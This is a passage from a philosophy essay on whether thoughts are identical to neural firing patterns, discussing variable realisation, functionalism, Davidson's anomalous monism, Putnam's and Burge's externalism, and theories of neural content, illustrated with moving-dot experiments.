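The simulations do help premise 2 indirectly. In the model, a change in one place could make up for a change in another, so a difference that matters to how a circuit works need not show up in what it does. The philosopher Ken Aizawa calls these "compensatory differences" and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that they allow exactly the same property, not just a similar one, to have different realisers. Firing patterns can compensate too, as when extra spikes from neuron C in the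 toy table cancelled out extra spikes from neuron A.

### Peacocks cut from hedges

Smart thought that variable realisation did not threaten the identity theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he compares brain states to topiary. Peacocks clipped from a box hedge may all have the same shape although the twigs inside them are arranged differently. Whether two things are alike depends on how abstractly we describe them. Smart expected his toothache today to be very similar to his toothache yesterday, quite similar to his wife's and somewhat similar to his cat's.

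The comparison works well for differences between trials. The individual spikes are like the twigs, and a difference of 3 between A and C is like the outline of the peacock. We can measure that difference without knowing what the viewer judged. This matters because a defender could otherwise describe N as "whatever firing goes with judging 'right'". All the patterns would then be alike, but we would learn nothing about the brain from that description.

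Drift is harder for Smart to deal with. In the two-neuron brain, subtracting one neuron's firing from the other's gives opposite results for "dog" on the two days, so the overall pattern has changed along with the details. Only the geometry has stayed the same, and a single burst has no geometry because geometry consists of relations between firing patterns.

Bermúdez and Cahen (2020), in *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, also look for a more abstract neural property. They agree that there is no prospect of reducing mental events to individual firing patterns, even within one species, but they don't conclude that reduction fails. They think more global properties are better candidates, such as the average firing rate of a population or the local field potential, which is the combined electrical signal of many cells near an electrode.

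Averages vary less than the patterns behind them, but they can lose the content, as adding up the spikes did in the two-neuron brain. An average over a small patch of MT might do better, because neighbouring neurons there tend to prefer similar directions. Researchers would have to find out, one area at a time, whether some global property distinguishes "right" from "left" and also stays the same for months.

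### Comparing like with like

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded 1999), Bechtel and Mundale argue that premise 2 looked plausible because philosophers described minds coarsely and brains finely. Putnam counted hunger in an octopus and a human as the same state, though they seek different foods in different ways, but he treated any difference between their brains as a difference in kind. If we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, the mental states and the brain states are both the same on a coarse description and both different on a fine one.

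They add that neuroscientists do not use the philosophers' notion of a brain state. A notion closer to the one neuroscientists use is activity in the same part of the brain, and they identify the same parts in different species. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the cortex in 1909, drew on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same number in each. Researchers also average brain scans over many people, and these averages would show very little if each person's brain did a task in a different place.

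For the dots, though, brain areas are too coarse a description, since MT is active whether the viewer judges "right" or "left". We need a finer description of the firing to tell the two judgements apart, and the variation appears at that finer level.

Bechtel and Mundale reply that when brain activity seems to differ without any mental difference, we usually haven't described the mental state finely enough. Perhaps the viewer was quicker or more confident on occasion 3 than on occasion 1, but what she judged was the same. Splitting her judgements by speed or confidence might give each finer type its own kind of firing. We would still have to ask what all the judgements with the content "right" have in common. The question is about content, so content determines how finely to describe the mental state.

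### Are the thoughts exactly alike?

Some critics apply the same argument to different species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Zangwill argued in 1992 that nobody had proved that different species share types of mental state. Mark Couch developed the point using Putnam's example of eyes. An octopus has only one visual pigment, so it is colour-blind, and it focuses by moving its lens rather than changing the lens's shape. Its eye and ours have similar but not identical functions. Bermúdez and Cahen report a similar argument about pain. Octopuses, like us, have cells that respond to mechanical damage, but they lack the cells that make extreme cold painful.

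This is a good reply to Putnam, and it may apply to monkeys that watch moving dots. A monkey's choice leads to an eye movement and a juice reward, whereas a person's judgement can also lead her to say "right", remember it next week or argue about it. The two states have different effects, so they may not be exactly the same type of state.

The reply is much weaker when applied to one person. If the viewer sees the same display on Monday and Friday, gives the same answer and draws the same conclusions from it, the main remaining reason to say she made two types of judgement is that her neurons fired differently. The reply also brings back Frege's problem when applied to different people. If a difference in firing always meant a difference in content, people with different brains might never really disagree about the dots.

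### When is a difference a different way of doing the job?

Not every physical difference produces a new realisation. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way, and so do a red one and a blue one. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two levers and a rack work in different ways. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro turned this into a test with four conditions, which Bermúdez and Cahen set out. For two things to be different realisations of one kind:

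1. one science must classify them as the same;
2. another science must classify them as different;
3. the features that make them different in the second science must be among those that make them the same in the first;
4. the differences must not simply match differences in how the two things do the job.

Two single-lever corkscrews with levers of different lengths fail the last condition, because the one with the longer lever is easier to use. Polger and Shapiro require variable realisations to be "differently the same", not just "differently different", meaning that they must do the same thing in different ways.

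On occasions 1 and 3 in the toy table, a neuron that subtracts C's firing from A's gets 3 both times. One explanation covers both occasions, so this looks like variation within a single realisation. Now suppose that in the two-neuron brain the receiving neuron's weights change along with the patterns, so that the owner always calls a dog an animal. On both days the receiving neuron subtracts the firing of the cell that fires more for furniture from the firing of the cell that fires more for animals. The two cells have swapped roles, but the process is the same, just as two corkscrews with levers on opposite sides work the same way. By Polger and Shapiro's test, then, even complete drift need not count as variable realisation.

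But here the mechanism works the same way throughout, while the firing that goes with a given judgement changes. The test therefore protects the claim that judging is a kind of mechanism at work, but not the claim that it is a kind of firing. This example shows why Danny Booth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, worried that very little separates Polger and Shapiro's identity theory from functionalism.

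Polger and Shapiro also use the test to reject a well-known experiment on ferrets as evidence of variable realisation. Experimenters rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the difference in the brain matches a difference in vision, so the case fails the fourth condition.

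That seems right about the ability to see, but it is less convincing about what an animal or person judges on one occasion. A viewer who couldn't use MT might instead work out the direction by remembering where groups of dots were a moment ago. She would be slower and make more mistakes. But when she concluded that the dots were moving right, she would be making the same judgement as everybody else, even though her brain had reached it in a different way. The argument about content depends on what she judges, not on how well she performs the task.

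### How far can the claim shrink?

Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Kim developed this reply into an account of "local reductions", on which each type of nervous system has its own identities between mental and physical states. Defenders often cite temperature as a precedent. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but a different quantity in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists still count the reduction of temperature as a great success.

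Temperature also varies in its realisation within one gas. Four molecules with energies of 1, 3, 5 and 7 units have the same average as four with 4 units each:

$$\frac{1+3+5+7}{4}=\frac{4+4+4+4}{4}=4.$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Bickle used this to answer the claim that variation within one brain rules out reduction. The reply succeeds to the extent that some neural quantity works like the average. For trials close together in time, a weighted sum of the neurons' firing seems to work this way. For trials weeks apart, it depends on the brain area and on how precise the answer has to be. Rule and colleagues found that fixed weights still worked on every day in the mouse parietal cortex, though slightly less well than newly fitted weights.

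Where no fixed quantity works, a defender can restrict the identity to one person for one week. Lewis's comparison with a lottery shows what this would leave out. Different numbers win in different weeks, and a statement of one week's winning number is true and useful to ticket holders, but it doesn't explain what it is for a number to win. The winning numbers share only the fact that somebody drew them. Similarly, "this week, her judging 'right' is firing of kind N" could explain why she gave a particular answer on Tuesday and predict what would happen if someone silenced those cells on Wednesday. It would not explain what Tuesday's judgement has in common with one she makes next month.

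The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what such narrow descriptions miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be nearly certain that he will dial 1 again, because we know what he saw, what he wants and what number he believes will bring help. Neurons and muscles can carry this out in countless ways, and a physiologist who describes one of them has not found the generalisation that covers them all. Similarly, if we know that the viewer judges "right" and wants to press the green key for "right", we can predict that she will press it this week or next year.

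A restriction is more respectable if we can state it without mentioning where the identity fails, as we can with "gases" but not with "this viewer until her firing patterns change". Kim restricted the identity to a type of physical structure, which he admitted would probably be narrower than a species. A defender could specify the exact wiring and excitability of every cell, and say that in any brain with this structure, judging "right" is firing of kind N. That claim has the form of a general law, but it might only ever apply to one brain, and only for a few days.

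If Horgan's suggestion about a single brain at a single moment were true, no restriction would help the identity theory. Recordings from the dot task give some reason to doubt it. A single weighted sum tracks a monkey's choice from trial to trial within a session, so the patterns for one choice have something in common during that session. This evidence is limited, because it comes from choices between two directions and from a brain area that may represent eye movements.

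### Either this pattern or that one

A defender could instead keep the identity fully general by listing every kind of firing that ever goes with the judgement:

$$J = N_1 \text{ or } N_2 \text{ or } N_3 \text{ or } \dots$$

Putnam mentioned this option and said that it "does not have to be taken seriously". One reason Block and Fodor gave for rejecting it is that the same physical state may accompany different thoughts at different times, which is why a list for "dog" failed in the two-neuron brain. Adding dates to the list avoids this problem, but the list then only records what happened at particular times and is no longer a law relating thoughts about dogs to firing patterns.

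Fodor doubted that such lists can appear in laws even when they don't overlap. It is a law that sunlight falling on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. The combined statement that sunlight falling on green plants *or* friction produces carbohydrates *or* heat is true, but it does not seem to be a law.

Kim agreed with Fodor that a list of different physical states is not a scientific kind, but used the point against him. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once took to be one. If all the jade we have tested is jadeite, we can't infer from it how nephrite behaves. Kim argued that if pain is one neural state in humans and another in octopuses, then pain is like jade, and we can have a science of each sort of pain but no single science of pain.

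The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several answers. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that many different things have a mass of one gram, yet we can generalise from some of them to the rest. Gene Witmer gave the example of a good night's sleep. Fodor distinguished kinds like jade, which are just lists, from kinds like pain, whose many realisers have something in common.

The judgement about the dots is closer to Fodor's second sort. When fewer dots move together, viewers take longer and make more mistakes. This holds across people and weeks, and in monkeys, so results from some cases carry over to others. The neural patterns may also be systematically related. If drift preserves the geometry, someone who knew how the space of patterns had rotated since Monday could work out Friday's pattern for "right" from Monday's. But then the rule connecting the patterns is what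 unifies them, and a list of the patterns leaves out that rule.

### The thought as a role

Putnam thought the identity theorists had picked the wrong thing to identify pain with. On his view, functionalism, pain is a state defined by how it is related to inputs, outputs and other states. He borrowed the idea from computing, where a machine's states are defined by a table of what it does next. A table for the dot task might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

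| Present state | Dots go right | Dots go left | Signal to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 90%: go to R; 10%: go to L | 10%: go to R; 90%: go to L | Look either way at random |
| R | Stay in R | Stay in R | Look right, then become undecided |
| L | Stay in L | Stay in L | Look left, then become undecided |

A system that follows this table is in state R whenever it is in the state that has R's role in the table. That state could be a pattern of spikes, a voltage in a chip or, as Putnam noted, something in a soul. A brain can follow the table with one set of patterns on day 1 and another on day 2, so variable realisation is no objection to defining R by its role. The table also allows for mistakes, since leftward motion sometimes leads to R.

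A real person's table would be enormous, and Block and Fodor doubted that mental states are machine-table states. They objected, among other things, that the theory can't plausibly separate lasting states such as beliefs from passing ones such as thoughts and sensations. The belief that Paris is in France and the judgement about the dots would both be entries in the table. Other functionalists define roles without machine tables, but they still have to decide how much a role includes. If the role of judging "right" includes its links to everything else a person thinks, two viewers who disagree about anything may not share it. If it includes only a few typical causes and effects, a monkey's state and a person's may both fill it.

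Functionalists and identity theorists may also be closer than they seem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an engineer's diagram has a box labelled "amplifier", and either a valve or a transistor can do the amplifying. Lewis used "pain" for the component that fills the role. A functionalist uses it for the role itself, but can agree that a neural state fills it. The recordings do not show whether "judgement" refers to the role or to the neural state that fills it.

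Polger and Shapiro think the comparison with computers has made variable realisation seem more obvious than it is. We can describe digestion as a process that takes in undigested food and gives out digested food, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer. Nor does a computer's ability to follow the table show that brains follow it in more than one way. They are right that variable realisation in brains needs evidence from brains, but functionalism doesn't depend on finding it. The judgement could be a role even if only one kind of firing ever filled it.

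### One event at a time

The other retreat is to token identity. Fodor argued that variation does not weaken the evidence for this view. Suppose that whenever someone judges "right", a neural event occurs at the same time and has the effects that make a judgement count as "right", but these events are of many neural kinds. He thought this would support token identity as well as a perfect match between mental and neural kinds would.

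Donald Davidson went further in *Mental Events* (1970), where he tried to derive token identity from the very absence of laws connecting mental and physical kinds:

1. Some mental events cause physical events. Her judgement, for example, makes her eyes move.
2. Whenever one event causes another, there is a strict law, one without exceptions, that covers the two events under some description.
3. No strict law mentions mental kinds such as judging or believing.
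4. So the strict law that covers her judgement and her eye movement must describe the judgement in physical terms.
5. An event that has such a description is a physical event. So her judgement is a physical event.

Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is "monism" because there is only one sort of event, and "anomalous" because mental kinds do not fall under strict laws. His reason for the third step was that we work out what people think by making sense of them as a whole. Suppose the viewer says "right" but presses the key for "left". We might decide that she judged "right" and confused the keys, or that she judged "left" and misspoke, depending on what else she believes and wants. Physicists don't use reasonableness as a standard when they describe electrons. Davidson thought that because different standards govern mental and physical vocabulary, no strict law can connect the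 two.

The second step is the most questionable. We are often sure that one thing caused another without knowing any strict law, and Davidson offered little argument that such a law must always exist. Even if one does, neuroscience has no strict laws either. If only basic physics has them, the argument shows only that her judgement is some physical event, perhaps one involving most of the particles in her head, and not that it is a burst of firing in a particular group of cells. Tyler Burge has argued separately that even token identity is false, because of what thoughts are about.

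The best-known objection to Davidson is that his view gives mental kinds no causal role. If her judgement causes her eyes to move only because a physical law covers the two events, the fact that it was a judgement, and a judgement of "right", seems irrelevant. In 1982 Ted Honderich compared this to putting some green French pears on a scale. The pears move the pointer because of their weight, not because they are green or French. Davidson replied that causation holds between events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties caused its effect. Few of his critics were satisfied, since we do seem to know that the colour of the pears made no difference.

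A better answer uses variable realisation itself. We can test whether a property made a difference by asking what would have happened if it had changed. Making the pears red would leave the pointer where it was. In the two-neuron brain, provided the receiving neuron has adjusted to the drift, changing the owner's judgement from "dog" to "table" changes her answer on both days. If we knew only that her neurons fired at (2, 10), we couldn't predict her answer without also knowing the day. So being a judgement of "dog", unlike being green or French, does make a difference to the outcome. The kind of judgement also predicts her answer over a longer period than the kind of firing does, though this doesn't give the judgement any power beyond that of the neurons that carry it out on each day.

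## Does what a thought is about depend on more than the brain?

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge described cases in which people could be alike in every firing pattern and still think different things. In these cases the firing doesn't settle what a person is judging, whether or not one kind of judgement can also go with many kinds of firing.

### Water on another planet

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet nearly identical to ours, where many of us have duplicates. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water", but its chemical formula is XYZ instead of H2O. Suppose a woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth know no chemistry. Each looks at a glass in front of her and says, "Here's a glass of water." The woman on Earth is talking about H2O and her duplicate is talking about XYZ, though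 nothing inside their heads explains the difference. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he wrote that the duplicates have the same thoughts. Burge argued in *Other Bodies* (1982) that their thoughts differ too. Suppose each woman hopes that there is some of what she calls "water" within twenty miles. A lake of H2O ten miles away would fulfil the Earth woman's hope but not her duplicate's, so they hope for different things. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two women couldn't be physically identical, but Burge pointed out that the argument works just as well for aluminium, which people needn't have inside them.

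Davidson notes in *Knowing One's Own Mind* that someone could resist the example by insisting that "water" applies to anything enough like water to drink and swim in. Both women would then be thinking about the same broad kind of liquid.

### Arthritis in the thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a case that does not depend on chemistry. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

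Suppose the same man had lived in a community where doctors and dictionaries also used "arthritis" for various other ailments, including the one in his thigh. Until he tells the doctor about his fear, everything in his body happens as before, including the sounds he hears and makes, the pains he feels and his neural firing. But when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", what he says is true. Burge concludes that he lacks the false belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, and probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all, since none of his words means arthritis. What the man does later makes no difference, because we could suppose that he dies as soon as he has spoken.

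Davidson was not convinced by this case. He had once believed that only calcium deposits cause arthritis. Suppose he and his friend Arthur, who knows that arthritis has other causes, both say "Carl has arthritis". On Burge's account, they express the same belief. But anyone reporting their opinions to a distant doctor would need to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. To Davidson, this suggested that the two beliefs were not quite the same. Burge can answer that a report without this addition would be true but misleading.

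Davidson nevertheless accepted the general conclusion, for a different reason. He held that all thought rests on causal connections between people and things around them. For example, if only sightings of the moon prompt a certain thought, it is probably the thought that the moon is there. A philosopher can therefore reject what Burge says about dictionaries and still accept externalism, the view that many thoughts have broad content, meaning content that depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history.

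Variable realisation and externalism both challenge type identity. With variable realisation, the judgement occurs without the firing, so the firing isn't necessary for it. The firing isn't sufficient either, because in Putnam's and Burge's cases it occurs without the judgement. In the two-neuron brain, one pattern also accompanied two judgements, but the neurons had changed roles between the two days, and a fuller description of the brain would have included that change. Even a complete description of the arthritis patient's brain, however, would be the same if he had lived in the other community. An identity theorist can still restrict her claim to people in the same surroundings, but those surroundings then help explain why the firing is that thought.

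### From water to moving dots

A viewer can judge that dots are moving right without relying on chemical expertise or dictionary definitions, so it is less clear that externalism applies to this judgement.

Her judgement depends on her surroundings in at least one way, since it is about the dots on her screen and not on somebody else's. But this dependence may be shallow. In an example of Burge's, Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If we secretly replace the apple with one that looks the same but is rotten inside, his belief becomes false. Burge thinks the content hasn't changed, and that Alfred has merely applied it to a different apple.

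In 1986 Burge made the stronger claim that what a visual state represents depends on the person's environment. He based this partly on David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system works out the shapes of objects from the light that reaches the eye. In his example, thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state, and a crack of the same size occasionally causes it too. A person in that state who is looking at a crack mistakes it for a shadow. But if she had lived in a world where only cracks ever caused that state, it would have represented cracks, and she would not have been mistaken. Gabriel Segal replied that in both worlds the state might represent a less specific category that includes both shadows and cracks. Philosophers who agree on the details of Marr's theory still disagree about this. According to *Content Computation and Externalism*, Kitcher, Davies and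 Shapiro side with Burge in taking visual content to be broad, while Segal and Morton take it to be narrow.

Segal's reply is less plausible for left and right. Imagine two monkeys with identical brains in mirror-image laboratories. The second monkey has worn lenses since birth that swap left and right, and the nerves between its brain and the rest of its body are crossed, so everything that enters or leaves its brain is reversed. The two brains have the same firing patterns throughout the monkeys' lives. When the dots move right in the first laboratory, they move left in the second. The first monkey looks right, the second looks left, and both get juice.

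It seems more natural to say that the second monkey judges "left" than that it judges "right", like the first, or that both judge only that the dots are moving sideways. If the second monkey judged "right", it would be wrong on every trial that earned it a reward. If both judged only that the dots were moving sideways, neither would be distinguishing right from left, though both choose the correct target. If so, the firing in the brain is not enough to determine the content of even this simple judgement. Part of the difference is in the monkeys' bodies, so someone could accept this and still deny that dictionaries or distant lakes affect what anybody thinks.

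### A content that duplicates share

Many philosophers have felt that Putnam's two women must have something mental in common, since they behave in exactly the same way. This shared element would be narrow content, which depends only on the thinker's internal state. Fodor proposed in the 1980s that it is a rule for getting from surroundings to ordinary contents:

$$f(\text{Earth})=\text{there is water here},\qquad f(\text{Twin Earth})=\text{there is XYZ here}.$$

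Both women have the same $f$. If $f$ depends only on their brains, an identity theorist might hope to match it with a kind of firing, though variable realisation would still be a problem. But $f$ isn't true or false until we say where the thinker is, so it isn't what either woman believes. Gibbons (1993), in *Identity without Supervenience*, doubts that anyone can give a satisfactory account of narrow content.

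Fodor still wanted a kind of content that depends only on the brain, because he thought that scientists classify things by what they can cause, and that being surrounded by XYZ rather than water makes no difference to what a mental state can cause. He compared classifying mental states by their surroundings to calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" while a certain coin of his was heads up and a "T-particle" while it was tails up. Turning the coin over would change every particle from one kind to the other, but physicists would have no use for the distinction.

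Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, replies with the example of two physically identical answering machines. One, sold to single people, plays the message "I love you". The other, sold to the Isle of View Hotel, plays "Isle of View". The sounds are the same, but a linguist would count them as different messages because of where the machines are. So a science can classify things by their surroundings without supposing any difference in the mechanism that produces them. The trouble with H-particles is that they don't help to explain anything. Egan still expects psychologists, given what they are trying to explain, to classify mental states by what is inside people. That prediction could come true even though Putnam's two women hope for different things.

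### Sunburn

Davidson argued that a thought can be entirely inside the head even if its content depends on things outside. He compared it to a sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though nobody can have one without the sun. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, one because of the sun and the other because of a lamp. Only the first person has a sunburn, but it is entirely in her skin. The viewer's judgement could likewise be an event in her brain that counts as a judgement about dots partly because of what caused it.

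The sunburn comparison seems to imply that a person can't know what she thinks, just as a dermatologist who could examine only the skin couldn't tell a sunburn from a burn made by a lamp. Davidson answered that if we ask Putnam's two women what they believe, each will use the word "water" and be right, because whatever gives the word its meaning in her first statement also gives it its meaning in her answer.

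Davidson held that having any thoughts at all depends on history. He imagined that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson said that it recognises nobody and has no thoughts until it has had time to interact with the world. On this view, a replica of the viewer created a second ago could have the same neural firing in front of the same screen and judge nothing. Many people will find this conclusion harder to believe than the premises that led to it.

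### Could the same burst have been a different thought?

Davidson thought that externalism helps to refute type identity but, if anything, supports token identity. Burge thought that it makes token identity implausible as well. Gibbons sets out Burge's argument roughly as follows:

1. Let $b$ be the neural event that goes with the patient's thought that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. If his community had used "arthritis" differently, $b$ would still have occurred, but he would not have had a thought with that content.
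3. No thought could have had a different content from the one it has.
4. So his thought is not $b$.

Davidson accepted the third premise, that mental events with different contents are surely different events. But he pointed out that the neural events in his and Putnam's examples are also different events, because they have different causal histories. This reply works for Twin Earth, where there are two women and two bursts of firing, but less well for the arthritis patient, because there is only one of him and we are asking what would have happened if other people had used the word "arthritis" differently. To reject the second premise, Davidson would have to say that this burst could not have occurred with a different history. It would follow, surprisingly, that a difference in how other people used a word could have prevented the burst.

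Gibbons rejects the third premise instead. Something can't be a table unless it has the purpose of a table, but the table in your kitchen could still have been something else, because somebody might have made that same object as a decoration. In the same way, a burst of firing that is the thought that one has arthritis might have been a different thought, or no thought. Burge supported the third premise by noting that we count thoughts as the same only if they have the same thinker, time and content. Gibbons answers that we also count physical objects as the same only if they are in the same place at the same time, yet any of them could have been somewhere else.

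He adds that the conflict doesn't depend on externalism. Suppose a burst has its content only because of its links to other states in the same brain. The burst could still have occurred without those links, so anyone who accepts the third premise has the same reason to deny that the burst is the thought. Identity theorists of every sort therefore need to deny the premise or identify the thought with something other than the burst alone.

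Burge had considered a similar comparison with written sentences. The same marks on paper might have meant something else, and some philosophers think of mental events as sentences in the brain. But Burge pointed out that we can identify a written sentence by its letters without knowing what it means, and he saw no reason to assume that we can identify a thought apart from its content. According to Delić (2019), in *Burge on Mental Causation*, he later gave much the same reply about sunburn. Physiologists can systematically identify sunburns from the state of the skin, but nobody can systematically identify thoughts from the state of the brain. This is a fair description of current science, but it shows only that we lack one kind of evidence for token identity, not that token identity is false.

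Some identity theorists find the third premise too plausible to give up. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, think it obvious that your belief about Obama could not have been about something else. They identify the belief with a burst of firing *taken as* having whatever gives it its content, such as a certain function. They compare this to the written word "cat", which might have meant "dog", although the word taken together with its history and use could not have. On their view both things exist, in the same place, and only the second has its meaning essentially. They argue that if a thing can have some properties essentially and others by accident, it would be arbitrary to admit only one of the possible combinations of essential and accidental properties.

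This answer keeps the thought in the brain and makes it physical, but it implies that a great many things exist where the burst is, one for each way of deciding which of its properties are essential. Place and Smart wanted to show that there was one event where the dualist saw two. Gibbons's answer is closer to their aim, and it requires only that a thought could have had a different content.

### What gives a pattern its content?

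If a burst of firing gets its content from its relations to other things, only some of those relations can determine that content. Causation alone is too broad a criterion. Eliasmith (2000) points out in *How Neurons Mean* that a dog causes the brain state that represents it, but so do the light that reaches the eye and the dog's ancestors. A cat in poor light may also cause that state, and the state should then count as a mistake, not as a correct representation of a cat.

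One solution is to appeal to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to. Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought experiences get their functions from evolution and thoughts get theirs from learning. When a monkey judges "right" although the dots have no net motion, its neural state still has the function of indicating rightward motion but fails to perform it. That failure is a reason to call the state mistaken, which measures of information could not provide.

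Ruth Millikan's theory puts more weight on whatever uses the state. Suppose a frog's visual system responds to a small dark thing and the frog snaps at it. The visual response helps the frog only if the thing is food, so on her view the response represents food. Others who appeal to function think it represents a small, dark, moving thing. Nicholas Shea's 2018 account also relies on functions, which may come from learning as well as evolution. It combines these with the correlations or structure in the brain that help an animal perform them. Since a replica made by lightning has no history of evolution or learning, Dretske and Millikan would have to agree with Davidson that it doesn't represent anything yet.

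These theories have an odd consequence when two brain areas use the same activity. The following example adapts one from Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*. Let $m$ be the strength of rightward motion and $c$ the redness of the dots, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be how far two neurons are firing above or below their usual rates:

$$n_1=\tfrac12 m+\tfrac12 c,\qquad n_2=\tfrac12 m-\tfrac12 c.$$

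Neither neuron reveals the direction or the colour by itself, but together they reveal both, since

$$m=n_1+n_2,\qquad c=n_1-n_2.$$

If the pattern is (3, 1), an area that adds the two numbers gets 4, which corresponds to strong rightward motion, while an area that subtracts the second from the first gets 2, which corresponds to somewhat red. On Dretske's view, the pattern might have the function of indicating both features, and it would then represent both. On Millikan's view, it would represent direction for one area and colour for the other. On Shea's view, what it represents would depend on whether each area's use of the information helps the animal do something it has the function of doing. On all three theories, we have to look at what the rest of the brain does with the pattern to know its content.

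### Several contents for one neural state

Hacohen and Vishne think that this situation is now normal in neuroscience. Their main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013) in which two monkeys watched moving dots, some red and some green. On each trial, a cue told the monkey whether to report the main direction or the main colour. Mante and colleagues recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, most of which responded to a mixture of direction, colour, cue and choice. But one weighted sum of the whole population's activity tracked direction and another, roughly at right angles to it, tracked colour, whichever feature the monkey had to report. The feature it was supposed to ignore still had a small effect on its choices.

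These results are averages over correct trials, so they don't show how much information each burst of firing carried. But they do show that a population of neurons can carry information about colour while the monkey is judging direction, so carrying information about a feature isn't the same as judging it.

Hacohen and Vishne draw the more radical conclusion that the contents of neural representations depend partly on researchers' interests, a view they also find in Cao (2022) and Egan. They argue that representing is exclusive, as legal marriage is in most countries. A state with the content "red" does not have the content "red or moving left", because green dots moving left would make only the second correct. So one state can have two contents only relative to two different things, just as someone might be married to one person under one country's law and to another person under another's.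 These things could be functions or later brain areas. But they are all present in nature at once, and Hacohen and Vishne think that only a researcher can consider one and leave the others out.

A realist, who thinks that neural states have their contents regardless of what interests researchers, can question that last step. The man in the example is married to one woman under one country's law and to another under the other's, even if nobody considers the two laws separately. Likewise, if the pattern (3, 1) represents direction for one brain area and colour for another, both facts can be true without anyone choosing between them. The realist can also deny that a single vehicle has both contents. A playing card shows its suit by one feature and its rank by another, and the sum of 4 and the difference of 2 are different features of the firing. An identity theorist who gives this reply has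 to identify the judgement "right" with having a certain sum, rather than with the whole pattern.

Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) gives researchers' interests a larger role. On her view, the neural vehicles and the computations they carry out are real, but the contents belong to an explanatory gloss that helps us see how the computations enable the animal to cope with its surroundings. For the dot task, the theory proper might describe a network that adds up noisy inputs until the total reaches a limit. The gloss is that the inputs are evidence of rightward motion. For the monkey in the mirror-image laboratory, the theory would be the same, but the gloss would change to "leftward". If Egan is right, there is no fact about content, beyond this gloss, for a firing pattern to be identical with.

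The realist will reply that the monkey earned its juice because its brain activity matched the motion of the dots, and would have done so even if nobody were studying it. Egan can accept the match but deny that it amounts to content. Her account is harder to extend to every thought, because a researcher who glosses a pattern as "rightward" must already be thinking about rightward motion. If the researcher's thought got its content only from someone else's gloss, that person's thought would need a gloss too, and so on. Hacohen and Vishne avoid this problem by limiting their conclusion to the representations that neuroscientists posit and leaving open whether thoughts have contents of their own.

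### Identity with more than the brain

Someone who accepts that surroundings matter could keep the identity theory but change what it identifies thoughts with. In *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, Myin and Zahnoun (2018) propose that experiences are identical to interactions between an organism and its environment. For example, feeling that a sponge is soft is squeezing it in a certain way. The feeling fades when the squeezing stops and changes when the hand squeezes harder, so the experience and the activity have matching features. Like Smart, they hold that if the experience and the activity are identical, there is nothing to explain about why they occur together.

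They think that the argument from variable realisation misses the point. When we say that a person and an octopus are both in pain, we are classing two sensations as similar for some purpose. Whether this grouping matches a physiologist's is a question about two sets of descriptions, whereas the identity theory, as they understand it, is about an experience and what observers can describe from outside. They can therefore still claim that each experience is some physical event or activity, but they give up looking for a physical kind that all experiences of pain, or all judgements of "right", have in common.

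Thought experiments about duplicates do not count against this view, because a woman who drinks H2O and her duplicate who drinks XYZ interact with different things. Myin and Zahnoun also dismiss the case of creatures that come into existence by a freak accident, because they think a possibility nobody could explain is a poor guide to what minds are.

But their theory is mainly about experience, which they think need not have content that could be true or false. It is harder to apply to the dots. Suppose a monkey sees the same recording of dots with no net motion twice, and each time makes up its mind before it can show its choice. It decides "right" the first time and "left" the second. Its history is almost the same both times, and it is doing the same thing with the same screen. The monkey's training and surroundings may explain why its options are right and left, but the difference between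 its two judgements is in its brain.

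## Do decoding and stimulation show which firing pattern is the thought?

If a monkey can judge the same display "right" one time and "left" the next, neuroscientists should be able to find the difference in its brain. They can record the activity that accompanies each decision, or change the activity and see whether the decision changes. They usually say they are looking for a neural correlate, but an identity theorist needs more than that.

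### What counts as a neural correlate

*What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2000) defines the correlate of a conscious state as a minimal neural system with a state that is sufficient, under certain conditions, for that conscious state. Most of the paper's examples are visual experiences, but it also mentions conscious thoughts, so the definition can cover the viewer's judgement.

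The word "minimal" keeps out irrelevant activity, since otherwise the whole brain would count as a correlate of everything. Suppose the viewer judges "right" whenever cell groups P and Q are both highly active, whatever group R is doing. P, Q and R together are then sufficient but not minimal. P and Q together are a correlate, and P alone is not. If high activity in two other groups, S and T, is also sufficient, the judgement has two correlates. Chalmers allows for this. Writing $N$ for the neural state and $J$ for the judgement, a correlate requires only

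$$N \rightarrow J \quad\text{(under the stated conditions)},$$

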